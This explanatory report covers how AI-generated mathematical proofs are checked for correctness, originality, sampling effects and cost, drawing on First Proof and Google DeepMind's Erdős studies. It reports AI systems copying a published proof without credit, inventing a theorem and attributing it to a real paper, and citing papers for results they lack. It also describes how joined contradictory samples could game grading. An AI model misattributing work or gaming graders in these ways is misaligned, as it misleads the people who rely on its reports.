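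Writing proofs in Lean used to take too much work for most research. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Checking such a proof can still require unusual hardware. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

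Individuals can now formally verify smaller proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. For part of the work on the Ramanujan Challenge, the organizers used a Claude subscription, which cost them $100 a month for three months.

### When a referee is still needed

If a proof has passed Lean's strictest checks and its statement uses only well-tested definitions, a referee has to read only the statement and the list of axioms and doesn't need to look for errors in the argument. If the statement depends on new definitions, the referee has to read those too, which for some subjects will take longer than reading an ordinary paper.

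Without a Lean proof or an answer a program can test, evaluators need an expert to read the argument. AI graders can help decide which proofs the expert reads first. They can also flag suspicious steps, as they did for the reviewers of the Ramanujan Challenge. But discarding every proof the graders marked down would have eliminated more than a third of the correct ones.

Open-ended questions need a referee for a different reason, to judge whether an answer is complete enough. Lean could have checked each proof in ProofCouncil's partial answer to problem 3 in First Proof's June batch, but someone would still have had to decide whether the proofs answered enough of the question to pass.

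## How do evaluators decide that a solution is original?

To find out whether a correct solution is new, someone has to compare it with the published literature, and sometimes with what specialists know but have never written down. Passing every check in Lean doesn't show that a proof is new, because a proof copied from a textbook would pass too.

### What can be new

A theorem can be new when its proof is not, and the other way round, so evaluators ask about each separately. Most solutions fit one of four descriptions:

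| Kind of solution | Example | How evaluators recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| New result | Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051 | Searches and experts turn up no earlier proof |
| New argument for a known result | ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5 in First Proof's June batch | The argument differs from the author's |
| Adaptation of a known argument | The June solutions to problem 2 | An expert recognizes the earlier proof |
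| Solution found in the literature | Aletheia's answer to Erdős problem 333 | The system names its source, or a reader finds one |

In First Proof, a "known" result is one that only the problem's contributors had proved. More than one of the descriptions can apply to a solution, because its parts may have different origins.

### Comparison with the author's proof

Unlike evaluators of open problems, First Proof's referees have the author's proof and the registered statement of what is new in it.

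Both were useful for problem 5, on heat flow with random noise and an extra push at temperature zero. In his statement, Jonathan Mattingly of Duke University listed several classical methods one might try. One uses Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with and without an added push. He explained that the push in this equation is too irregular for those methods, so the contributors had worked with a weaker property instead.

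ProofCouncil found an estimate that controlled the push, which made the route through Girsanov's theorem work. The estimate and the human proof both use the stochastic sewing lemma, but in different ways. Mattingly had explained in advance why the direct route seemed unworkable, so the referees could call the argument novel without relying on hindsight.

Problem 9 was to interpret certain coefficients as counts of objects. In the three AI solutions that passed, the coefficients count three different kinds of object, and in the contributors' solution they count a fourth. The referees liked ProofCouncil's solution best of the AI solutions, and found it simpler than the contributors' but more contrived.

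A solution that resembles the author's proof may still be original. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 6 followed the same general strategy as Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy's proof, though a referee found "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Greene and McCoy had not published their proof, and they had described the argument as "rather novel" in their statement. If they were right, the model found a new idea on its own.

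Someone else may have published the idea behind a solution years ago. Referees can't tell this from the proof alone, so they have to know the earlier work or find it.

### Arguments borrowed without credit

Richard Schwartz wrote problem 2 with his own earlier work in mind. In 2025 he had published a theorem that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, the loop made by giving the strip a half-twist and joining its ends. In the First Proof version, the strip consists of flat triangles that stretch and shrink according to certain rules, so the published theorem does not apply directly. Schwartz wrote in his statement that an AI would have to either find its own proof or recognize that his paper was relevant, understand it and translate it into the new setting. He added that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble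 his.

All three passing solutions translated Schwartz's proof. Abouzaid and colleagues report that ProofCouncil adapted parts of his paper line by line without citing it, keeping terms such as "T-patterns" and "bends" and the labels B, T, D and H. UCLA's harness used the same four labels and cited two earlier authors on Möbius bands but not Schwartz. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited him only as background for the second half of its solution, although the first half was the one that followed his proof closely. The organizers write that referees would have treated such borrowing in a human submission as plagiarism.

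Matching labels are unusually strong evidence that one solution drew on another, because two people who arrive at the same idea independently are unlikely to choose the same four letters for the same four objects.

Only half of ProofCouncil's solution was derivative, however, so neither "derivative" nor "original" describes the whole. The second half of the problem requires examples that come arbitrarily close to the limit of √3, and ProofCouncil found a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees.

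The evidence of borrowing was weaker for problem 1, on structures and their symmetries. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both used arguments similar to a published technique of the logician Turetsky. Neither mentioned him or the later papers that use his technique, and every referee of the two solutions objected. One considered it "reasonably likely" that the systems had encountered Turetsky's work, partly because the title of his paper shares keywords with the problem. This was an inference, and a system could have reached the technique by itself. The referees wanted the citations either way, as a journal would from a human author who had rediscovered a known method.

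In problem 3, Momus repeated an argument by Alon, Emek, Feldman and Tennenholtz without naming them. The human contributors had built on the same argument and credited it in their registered statement.

Some citations give an earlier author too much credit. For problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of Larry Guth's paper, but all three referees noticed that the reference was false. Guth had written in advance that the novelty of his own proof was a new way to distinguish the problem from a simpler, solved one, and ChatGPT's solution contained no such idea.

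*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's researchers saw similar errors in their own system. Without web access, their model sometimes made up whole papers. After extensive training in using search tools, it rarely did so, but it still cited real papers for results they do not contain. This second kind of error is harder to catch, because a quick search confirms that the paper exists.

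Bad citations were common in June, even though every system had instructions to cite carefully (Harvard FAS). The referees flagged missing or wrong citations in at least 11 of the 17 passing solutions, including two that the editors rated essentially flawless. Under the grading rules, a correct proof could pass despite poor attribution, so a pass in June is weak evidence of originality.

In October, when attribution had its own score, First Proof found adequate citations in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems and ProofCouncil solved nine, so at least three of GPT-6 Astra's correct solutions and at least two of ProofCouncil's lacked adequate citations. Both systems could search the web for earlier work.

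These figures are still an improvement on June, when the referees found fault with the citations in nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions and six of ProofCouncil's nine. The comparison is rough because the scoring changed. Both sets of figures may also understate the citation problems, because a referee can't notice that a citation is missing if they have never come across the paper.

### Google DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems

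First Proof's contributors know the literature around their own problems, but an obscure open problem may have no such expert. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" on erdosproblems.com means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems labeled open on the site.

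That December, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. The agent's own checker approved 212 answers. Mathematicians then went through these, although most of the first readers were not specialists in the relevant fields. Specialists examined the most promising answers and consulted outside experts when they could not tell whether a correct solution was new. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the results:

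| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's checker approved | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressed to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 5 |

The other 50 correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not meant, often a trivial one. In most cases Aletheia had used a legitimate but unintended meaning of a technical term, because it had not been given the website's conventions. Other problems contained a copying error or an omission. The website had copied problem 75 accurately from a paper in which Erdős himself had misstated it.

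Of the 13 answers that addressed the intended question, eight were to problems already solved in the literature. Aletheia found five of those published solutions itself. It solved the other three problems correctly, and the team later found that someone else had published a solution to each. The remaining five answers seemed to be new: complete solutions to problems 652 and 1051, and solutions to one part each of problems 654, 935 and 1040.

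That last figure fell from nine to five because the team and outside experts found earlier work, not because anyone found mistakes in the proofs. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, which appeared in February, the team also counted problem 935 as a rediscovery, leaving four new answers and nine that were already in the literature.

For Feng and colleagues, checking the proofs was not the hardest part. The longest and most laborious step was finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended question. Several examples show why a search can fail:

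- A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089. Its authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem.
- Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the question.
- Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from a 2012 exam that helped select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Aletheia found a simple counterexample to problem 397. Later, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, found the same one. Formal checking could not have revealed the counterexample's connection to a school competition.

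A literature search can disprove a solution's novelty by finding one earlier paper that contains it, but it can't prove novelty. Feng and colleagues therefore call their classification an upper bound on novelty. They find it plausible that mathematicians had already discovered even the solutions that still appear original, but never published them because they seemed too minor.

This suspicion is most reasonable for easy, neglected problems. It is much less reasonable for the unit distance conjecture (Erdős problem 90) and Erdős problems 146 and 183, all of which AI has solved. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, all three were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers, so specialists would probably have known of an earlier solution.

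The study's success rate is limited evidence. Nobody graded the 488 answers that the checker did not approve, and the first readers worked quickly, so the team may have missed some correct solutions. The underlying model is also a year old. But on Tao's advice, the team published its failures along with its successes, so readers can see that 700 attempts produced 13 answers to intended questions.

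### What the logs can show

Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning records for the three rediscovered solutions to check whether it had taken any of them directly from a paper. They found no sign that it had.

Such a log can show that a system opened a paper, but not what the model learned in training. A model may reproduce an argument from its training data without any record of where it came from. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". They also point out that a model can learn a solution indirectly, from a later text that repeats it.

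The First Proof organizers publish the systems' logs, so a reader could check whether the systems fetched Turetsky's paper for problem 1. Finding it would settle the question, but if it isn't there, the model could still have learned the technique in training.

An expert's memory can sometimes fill this gap. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate and co-author of the Google DeepMind study, had helped obtain solutions to four other Erdős problems with GPT-5.2 Pro. He stresses that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones. The solution to problem 205 resembles a heuristic argument that Wouter van Doorn had posted in the website's discussion thread. The solutions to problems 401, 728 and 729 seem to draw on work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. All four count as new solutions in the study's survey, but someone who knew only that the problems had been open would overestimate how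 much of the thinking was new.

### A scale for autonomy and novelty

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* proposes that every AI-assisted result should carry two ratings, much as engineers rate self-driving cars by level. A letter stands for autonomy:

- **H**: people produced the core mathematics, and AI gave minor help, such as a literature search or a routine proof.
- **C**: people and AI both made essential contributions.
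- **A**: AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

A number from 0 to 4 stands for the significance of the result, whoever found it:

| Level | Meaning | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or an exercise for doctoral students |
| 1 | Minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a research paper |
| 2 | Publishable research | Good enough for a reputable research journal |
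| 3 | Major advance | On a par with papers in the five leading general journals |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | Important for a generation |

Erdős problem 1051 shows how the ratings work. It asks whether certain rapidly converging sums, built from products of neighboring terms in a sequence, are always irrational. A person gave the AI agent Aletheia the problem as Erdős and Ronald Graham had stated it in 1980, and it returned a correct solution. People fixed minor inaccuracies and rewrote the text but did not change the core of the argument, so the solution is rated A for autonomy.

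The significance rating is 1. Earlier papers had dealt with closely related problems but not solved this one, and the solution did not obviously come from any previous human argument. But it used a classical idea, and the team's experts did not think it amounted to a research paper. The full rating is therefore A1. The team rated the other new Erdős solutions A0. Problem 652, for example, follows immediately from published results.

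Barreto and four colleagues then extended the solution to problem 1051. They proved a version for products of more than two terms and asked Gemini 3 Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". The model proposed one but supported it only with informal reasoning. The mathematicians weakened one of the assumptions, completed the proof and found examples showing that the result could not be improved. Their paper, rated C2, is more significant than the original solution, but less of it came from AI.

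The word "solved" alone would not show that difference. For the extension and two other papers, Feng and colleagues also publish a short card that lists who contributed what and links to the raw prompts and outputs, so that outsiders can check the letter themselves.

The number is harder to check, because the team rated its own results and says that only experts in the particular subject can judge significance. Level 2 is deliberately broad and covers most papers by professional mathematicians, from very minor ones to extremely influential ones. The team left out problem 397 because the scale has no place for a correct solution that already exists in the literature. Evaluators therefore have to finish the literature search before they can assign a rating.

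In February, the team knew of no autonomous result close to level 3. The unit distance result in May is a much stronger candidate for that level. Adamczewski and Bloom call the solutions to the unit distance problem and to problems 146 and 183 a "watershed moment".

### Does recombining known methods count?

When First Proof began, Abouzaid told Scientific American that the team had looked for problems that required some originality rather than a mix of standard techniques. He said the correct AI proofs he had seen by mid-February had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", while he and his colleagues were trying to build 21st-century mathematics.

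According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tao by contrast accepted in his lecture at the International Congress that applying or recombining known results can be legitimate research.

The statements that First Proof's contributors registered before the second-batch test support Tao's view. For problem 3, the main novelty was the link to an existing conjecture. For problem 10, the contributors described their argument as an analogue, in a harder setting, of an existing argument for groups. If recombining and adapting existing work did not count as original, these human proofs would not be original either. The main difference between the contributors and the systems that borrowed Schwartz's proof is that the contributors named their sources.

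Bloom's position falls between the two. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* on its open problems, he writes that AI has so far made progress with existing ideas, often in creative and unexpected ways. He compares known mathematics to a spiky shape and says AI has become good at filling the gaps between the spikes by connecting distant fields, which he considers invaluable. He wants to know whether AI can also push the outer boundary by inventing techniques that aren't combinations of known ones.

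Daniel Litt doubts that anyone can draw such a boundary cleanly. "Nothing in math is totally without precedent," he told Scientific American in February. He also thinks that experts can judge some solutions, such as those that break an existing record, only in retrospect, when they can see whether the system did something new or just applied more computing power to old ideas.

*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes a mechanical test for papers written by people. An evaluator should subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand, and give credit for what remains, such as the choice of problem or a decisive observation. This would give referees something to measure, but the result would depend on when the test was applied. A lemma that counted as original in 2024 might not count two years later, because the tools had improved. The test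 also becomes unreliable once a paper is public, because a model may reproduce the argument from the paper itself.

Bloom would instead look at whether mathematicians later use a solution's methods to solve other problems, and whether those methods change how they understand the subject. The unit distance result has already passed part of that test. Its ingredients were not new, but it added deep results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, to the tools that researchers in combinatorics use. For other results, Bloom expects the answer to take years or even decades.

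## What changes when several samples are compared, selected or joined?

A finished proof does not show how many attempts came before it. That number matters to anyone who wants to use the model, because if it succeeds only after nineteen failures, someone has to find the good proof among the twenty attempts.

A reported success can therefore mean several things:

- **Single-sample success**: the model produces one sample, and it is correct.
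- **Success in at least one of k samples**: the model produces k samples, and at least one is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which.
- **Best of k**: a person or a model chooses one of the k samples, and the chosen one is correct.
- **Success after concatenating samples**: someone joins several samples into one text. Either a model merges them into one proof, or graders receive the joined text as it stands.

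### From one sample to several

If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one is correct is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a single-sample success rate of 20%, for example, has a 67% chance of at least one success in five samples.

Testers do not know p, so they produce n samples, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. The standard estimate of success in at least one of k samples is

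1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Suppose that two of ten samples are correct and k is 4. There are 210 groups of four, and 70 of them contain no correct sample, so the estimate is 67%. Putting 2/10 into the simpler formula would give only 59%, because that calculation also counts groups in which the same sample appears twice.

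Testers have to apply these formulas to each problem separately and then average the results. Suppose a model's single-sample success rate averages 50% over ten problems. If it has a 50% chance on every problem, four samples raise the average chance of at least one correct solution to 94%. If it always solves five problems and never solves the other five, four samples leave that average at 50%.

Real test results lie between these extremes. In Epoch AI's trial of GPT-5 Pro on 48 hard problems, the model solved six problems in each of two runs. Four were the same in both, so the second run raised the total only from six to eight. If all 48 had been equally hard, the two runs would have had less than one solved problem in common on average, and the total would have been about eleven.

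### A proof with four lemmas

Suppose a proof needs four lemmas, and each sample proves each lemma correctly with probability 0.6, independently of the other lemmas and the other samples. One sample proves all four with probability 0.6⁴, or about 13%. With four samples, the chance that at least one contains a complete proof is 1 − (1 − 0.6⁴)⁴, or about 43%.

A perfect merger of the four samples does much better, because it can take one lemma's proof from the first sample and another's from the third. For any given lemma, at least one of the four samples has a correct proof with probability 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97.4%. The merger succeeds only if this is true of all four lemmas, which has probability 0.974⁴, or 90%.

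This calculation assumes that every sample divides the proof into the same four lemmas, and that the merger recognizes a correct proof of a lemma whenever there is one and adds no mistakes. But two samples may define the same term differently, so a lemma from one may not fit the argument in the other.

The least realistic assumption is that the samples are independent. Samples from the same model share the same training, so if one misstates a theorem, the others may do the same. The following table shows what happens if, for some lemmas, either all four samples prove the lemma or none does.

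| Lemmas that stand or fall together | One sample | At least one of four | Perfect merger of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 43% | 90% |
| One | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| All four | 13% | 13% | 13% |

Such a shared error occurred on problem 3 of First Proof's June batch, which is about weighted coin tosses. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on almost the same two unsupported lemmas. One compares the weighted sum with a simpler average, and the other estimates how often that average reaches its mean. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, neither system gave a valid proof of either lemma. A merger of the two solutions would therefore have had no valid proof of them to use.

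Poor selection also lowers the figures. The 43% for best of four counts a success whenever at least one sample is a complete proof, even if nobody identifies which one. If a selector picks out a complete proof 80% of the time when there is one, best of four succeeds 34% of the time. If the selector chooses at random, the figure falls to 13%, the same as for a single sample.

The success of merging also depends on how reliably the merger picks correct lemmas. A merger that always picks a correct version of each lemma when one exists succeeds 90% of the time. If it picks a correct version only 90% of the time, its success rate falls to 59%. If it picks at random, its success rate is 13%, no better than that of a single sample.

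### How flawed proofs get through

A selector can also accept a flawed proof, and each additional sample gives it another chance to do so. Suppose an AI checker accepts 5% of flawed proofs, and a model produces twenty flawed proofs. If the checker's mistakes are independent, it accepts at least one with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the accepted proof and the 5% figure will trust the proof far too much.

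A second checker with the same error rate would reduce the 64% to about 5%, provided that the two make their mistakes independently. Checkers built on similar models often don't. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* compared four AI checkers on 21 proofs from First Proof's February problems, running each checker three times:

| Checker | Flawed proofs accepted, of 10 | Valid proofs rejected, of 11 |
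|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reading the whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Codex 5.4, reading the whole proof | 2 | 3.67 |
| Codex 5.4, reading one sentence at a time | 1 | 2 |
| Codex 5.4, required to justify every step in detail | 0 | 3 |

The numbers are averages over the three runs. Three of the checkers accepted Aletheia's flawed proof of problem 7 every time, so rerunning any of them would have seemed to confirm the proof. The fourth found the error but also rejected three valid proofs, partly because it lacked knowledge of conventions that specialists leave unstated. These rates may not apply to ordinary samples, because the set is small and includes some proofs chosen because they were deceptive.

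A model can compare several proofs and choose the best, instead of checking each one separately. In a tournament, for example, it compares proofs in small groups, and the winners go on to the next round. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) found that combining tournaments with separate judgments of each proof made better use of computing power. It also found that the wording of the judge's prompt greatly affected the results.

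A tournament always produces a winner, even if every sample is flawed. A system that uses one still needs a way to return nothing.

### Selection by people and by programs

OpenAI did not say how many attempts its staff had chosen from on some of the February problems, which makes its claim of five successes in ten problems hard to interpret. If all the problems were equally hard and staff always picked a correct attempt when there was one, a model with a 50% chance of success per attempt would solve five on average with one attempt at each problem. A model with a 21% chance would solve about as many with three attempts at each, as would a model with a 13% chance and five attempts.

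Google DeepMind reported two outputs per problem, one from each of two versions of Aletheia. Feng and colleagues add that the team had also started a third version but stopped it to save computing costs soon after it produced solutions to problems 2 and 9. To keep to two outputs per problem, the team did not run version B on those problems until the evening of the deadline, and it submitted its choices without reading the results. If the team had chosen from all three outputs, the correct label for those problems would have been best of three.

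Together, the two versions solved only one or two more problems than either did alone. One reason is that both returned candidate proofs for the same six problems and nothing for the other four. If each had picked six of the ten at random, the chance of an exact match would have been 1 in 210, so the same problems were evidently too hard for both.

Because the team misjudged version A's solution to problem 10, it put forward version B's, which was also correct but, according to the experts, not as good.

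A program can select among samples more reliably when it can test each answer directly, as the verifiers in FrontierMath: Open Problems do. Epoch AI runs each problem four times, with an output budget of a million tokens (short pieces of text) per run. If the verifier works as intended, it picks out any correct answer, so choosing the best of four samples succeeds whenever at least one of them is correct.

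The result of four runs still depends partly on luck. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem in each run has a 19% chance of solving it at least once in four. A model with a 20% chance per run fails all four times 41% of the time, so four failures do not show that a model can't solve the problem.

Lean can do the same job for proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes an agent that coordinates many smaller agents with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies earlier attempts and keeps the more promising ones. The agent solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted. Because Lean rejects flawed proofs, the smaller agents could produce any number of them without much increasing the risk of a false success. However, more attempts make it more likely that an agent will find a proof that exploits an error in the formal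 statement.

### How harnesses generate and select proofs

First Proof gives each system one attempt per question, but a harness can call its models as often as its developers like within the 24 hours. In June, the organizers also set no limit on tokens. One attempt by a harness may therefore involve many complete drafts of a proof.

Even a single plain prompt can lead to many attempts, so counting prompts can undercount attempts. Scientific American reports that OpenAI released the prompt behind its proof of one previously unsolved problem. The prompt included instructions to delegate work to as many as 64 agents in parallel and to "spend at least 8 hours on this".

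Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, explain how the harness with the highest score in June works:

1. An "author", GPT-5.5 Pro, writes a proof and keeps separate notes on ideas and failed attempts.
2. A "critic", the same model in a separate conversation, looks for errors and gaps.
3. The author revises the proof. It can put specific questions to a council consisting of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and another GPT-5.5 Pro, which answer without seeing one another's replies. It can also ask an agent with mathematical software to test a claim.
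4. Every three rounds, the harness resets the critic's memory so that earlier discussions do not influence its judgment.
5. When the critic accepts the proof, a fresh critic reads it as well. The harness stops early only if the fresh critic accepts it and the author considers it finished. Otherwise, work continues until the harness reaches its limit on rounds, money or time.

ProofCouncil therefore mostly improves one proof, whereas best of k chooses among complete proofs written separately. The author in ProofCouncil can get stuck, repeatedly patching the same gap in a strategy that will not work. Schmitt and colleagues suggest running several authors and critics in parallel to explore different strategies, but this would cost much more.

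Each round of revision also gives the critic another chance to make a mistake. On problem 10 in June, the original critic accepted the proof in seven rounds. Each time, a fresh critic rejected it, and the human referees later agreed that it was incomplete. The original critic had followed the earlier discussion, which may have made it too easy to persuade.

The critics were wrong about two other problems. On problem 8, they accepted a proof that the editors later rejected. On problem 3, they rejected every version of the solution, but ProofCouncil submitted the latest one anyway and it passed. If ProofCouncil had submitted only proofs that its critics accepted, it would have lost one of its six successes and still submitted the failed proof for problem 8.

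Schmitt and colleagues later asked GPT-5.5 Pro to review the failed proof of problem 8. The model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It recommended major revisions after seeing the human solution, and after reading the referees' reports it agreed that the central claim was unproved. A critic in a live test would have neither the human solution nor the referees' reports.

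Before the June test, the team also ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from mathematicians, mostly at ETH Zurich. The 21 responses from those mathematicians were as follows:

| Judgment | Problems |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Possibly complete, awaiting full verification | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No apparent errors but little progress | 4 |
| Solution to an easier version of the problem | 2 |

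None of these mathematicians found a false proof among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem. The critic seems to have been fairly good at stopping false claims, though some of the reviews were provisional and the team changed the harness between runs. The critic is less likely to detect when the author has solved an easier problem than the one stated, because it tends to interpret the problem statement the same way as the author does.

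Abouzaid and colleagues publish the UCLA harness's code but do not describe how it generates or selects proofs. The harness and a single query to its base model got different results mainly on problems that neither solved. On problem 8, the editors judged that the harness's proof needed major revisions and rejected the base model's attempt, and on problem 10 they did the reverse. The harness's additional calls changed some of the proofs but did not raise the number that passed.

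### Samples joined for a model to merge

Published examples of joined samples in research mathematics are rare. The clearest comes from First Proof's February round. Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff, who also worked on the Aletheia report, used the public version of Gemini 3 Deep Think to generate several samples for problem 10, then asked it to concatenate and compare the two strongest.

Problem 10, on efficient computation with incomplete data, requires a method that repeats the same kind of calculation many times, so the amount of computation in each repetition matters. The unknown is a table with n rows and r columns, and there are q data points.

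The joined text presents two approaches in full. Approach 1 summarizes the data once at the start. Each iteration then takes roughly n²r + nr² operations, regardless of the number of data points. Approach 2 starts faster but goes through all the data points in every iteration, which takes roughly n²r + qr operations. For a table with n = 1,000 rows, r = 10 columns and q = 100 million data points, each iteration takes about 10 million operations with Approach 1 and a billion with Approach 2.

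The model compared the samples and chose between them, recommending Approach 1 for large datasets and Approach 2 when memory or preparation time is limited. It did not merge them as the four-lemma example does, which would have meant combining parts of both into one method.

Feng and colleagues say that with many data points, the recommended approach needs fewer operations per iteration than the problem author's solution. They report expert verdicts on Aletheia's solutions but not on the joined text. They don't say how good each sample was before joining, so readers can't tell from this example how much the joining helped. Feng and colleagues describe the work as not strictly autonomous because people generated the samples and directed the comparison.

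ProofCouncil is a similar example with better grading, although it combined suggestions instead of complete samples. For problem 3 in June, GPT-5.5 Pro contributed useful ideas as a council member, Claude Opus 4.7 suggested a correct direction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro pointed out relevant analogies. The author wrote a single proof, which passed the blind grading. But the team did not run the system on this problem without the council, so nobody knows whether the author needed those suggestions.

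### Joined samples handed to graders

If graders receive several samples in one text, they have to select among them. In the four-lemma example, a grader looking for one complete proof in the joined text will find it 43% of the time, while a grader willing to combine correct lemmas from different samples could assemble a proof up to 90% of the time. The system would get credit for the increase, even though it comes from the grader's work.

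The problem is worse if the samples contradict each other. Suppose the question is whether a statement is true, and a system submits one argument that it is true and another that it is false. If graders give credit for any valid proof in the text, the system can succeed without indicating which answer is correct. A mathematician who did not already know the answer would still have to find out which argument was wrong.

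Whether this tactic raises a system's score depends on the scoring rule. First Proof's October scale ran from −1 to 1. If one of the two arguments is a valid proof but the system cannot tell which, submitting one at random gives it an expected score of 0. If it submits both and graders score only the better one, it gets 1. If graders treat the whole text as a single claim, it should lose the point because of the false argument. Graders can avoid the ambiguity by requiring one final answer and ignoring any argument for a different one.

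No published test in research mathematics is known to have graded contradictory samples joined in this way. The closest example is Aletheia's flawed proof of problem 7 from February, which contains two arguments in a single sample. Both use the same false claim to support the same conclusion, so having two did not help.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, which used that proof to test AI checkers, has its checker accept a text containing several proofs if at least one is valid from beginning to end. This rule is reasonable when all the proofs have the same conclusion, since a theorem needs only one valid proof. But if the samples contradict each other, the rule would reward a system for not choosing between them.

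A length limit makes joining samples less attractive. First Proof's 12-page limit in June would have left a system little room for two full attempts at a hard problem.

### What the extra attempts cost

Abouzaid and colleagues give the costs for June, and First Proof gives three totals for October:

| System | Batch | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | June | $3,186 | $531 |
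| UCLA harness | June | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | June | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | June | $1,014 | $1,014 |
| ProofCouncil | October | $1,888 | $210 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | $36 | $5 |
| Humanize | October | About $2,000 | No problems solved |

The October announcement does not give costs for Siege or MerLean. The figure for Momus is an estimate from its token counts and Google's list prices. ProofCouncil's June total leaves out problem 6, for which the system submitted nothing. Renting servers for all four systems in June cost less than $35 in total.

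ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June and 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra in October. The ratio rose because the cost of a single query fell faster than ProofCouncil's cost, which fell by about 40%. In October, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra for an additional $1,852, or $926 per extra problem. Some of that gain may have come from a different model rather than the harness, since First Proof lists GPT-6 Astra Pro among ProofCouncil's models and the organizers did not test that model on its own.

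ProofCouncil's June bill varied greatly from problem to problem:

| Problems | ProofCouncil | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7 and 9, which both systems solved | $215 | $46 |
| 3 and 5, which only ProofCouncil solved | $1,025 | $27 |
| 4, 8 and 10, which neither solved | $1,945 | $32 |

The harness stopped early on the problems that a single query could also solve. About 60% of its cost came from problems it did not solve. The UCLA harness had more even costs, between $189 and $757 per problem. On the five problems that both it and single queries to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved, the UCLA harness cost $1,965 and the single queries cost $57.

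Reported costs can easily leave out failed attempts. *h1* (2026), a paper on a system that writes proofs in Lean, gives the average cost of successful searches only and states that this is not the total cost. It does count failures in the success rate. Calculated the same way, ProofCouncil's June cost would be $207 per solved problem, compared with $531 when failures are included.

The gap between the cost per attempt and the cost per solved problem grows when most attempts fail. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* gives a cost of "a few hundred dollars per problem" for the agent that solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems. If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, for example, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each solved problem. If only the successful searches cost that much, the figure is little help in estimating the cost of a new result.

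First Proof warns that access to computing power could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. In October, a query cost roughly $4 and a ProofCouncil run roughly $190. A mathematician with one problem could afford either, but the difference matters more to someone who wants to try hundreds.

A fairer test of a harness would give its base model the same budget. ProofCouncil's June spending would have paid for about 30 queries to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on each problem. If each query independently had a 5% chance of producing a correct proof, there would be a 79% chance of getting at least one correct proof from 30 queries. A checker with a 5% false-acceptance rate would also accept one or two flawed proofs on average, so someone would still have to choose among the accepted proofs. First Proof did not run this comparison, so its results cannot show whether ProofCouncil's method of revising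 one proof works better than asking the same question 30 times and selecting carefully from the answers.

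## Can outsiders reproduce a result with a public model and human guidance?

First Proof can report every attempt and its cost because the organizers run the systems themselves. For the most famous AI results of 2026, a company ran its own model, and outsiders had to work with whatever it chose to publish. People use the word "reproduce" for several different checks on such results:

- **Rechecking the proof**: mathematicians or a program such as Lean examine the published argument. This can establish that the result is correct, but not how the system arrived at it.
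- **Rerunning the system**: someone gives the same model the same prompt again. This can establish that the system produces the proof without undisclosed help, and repeated runs show how often it does so.
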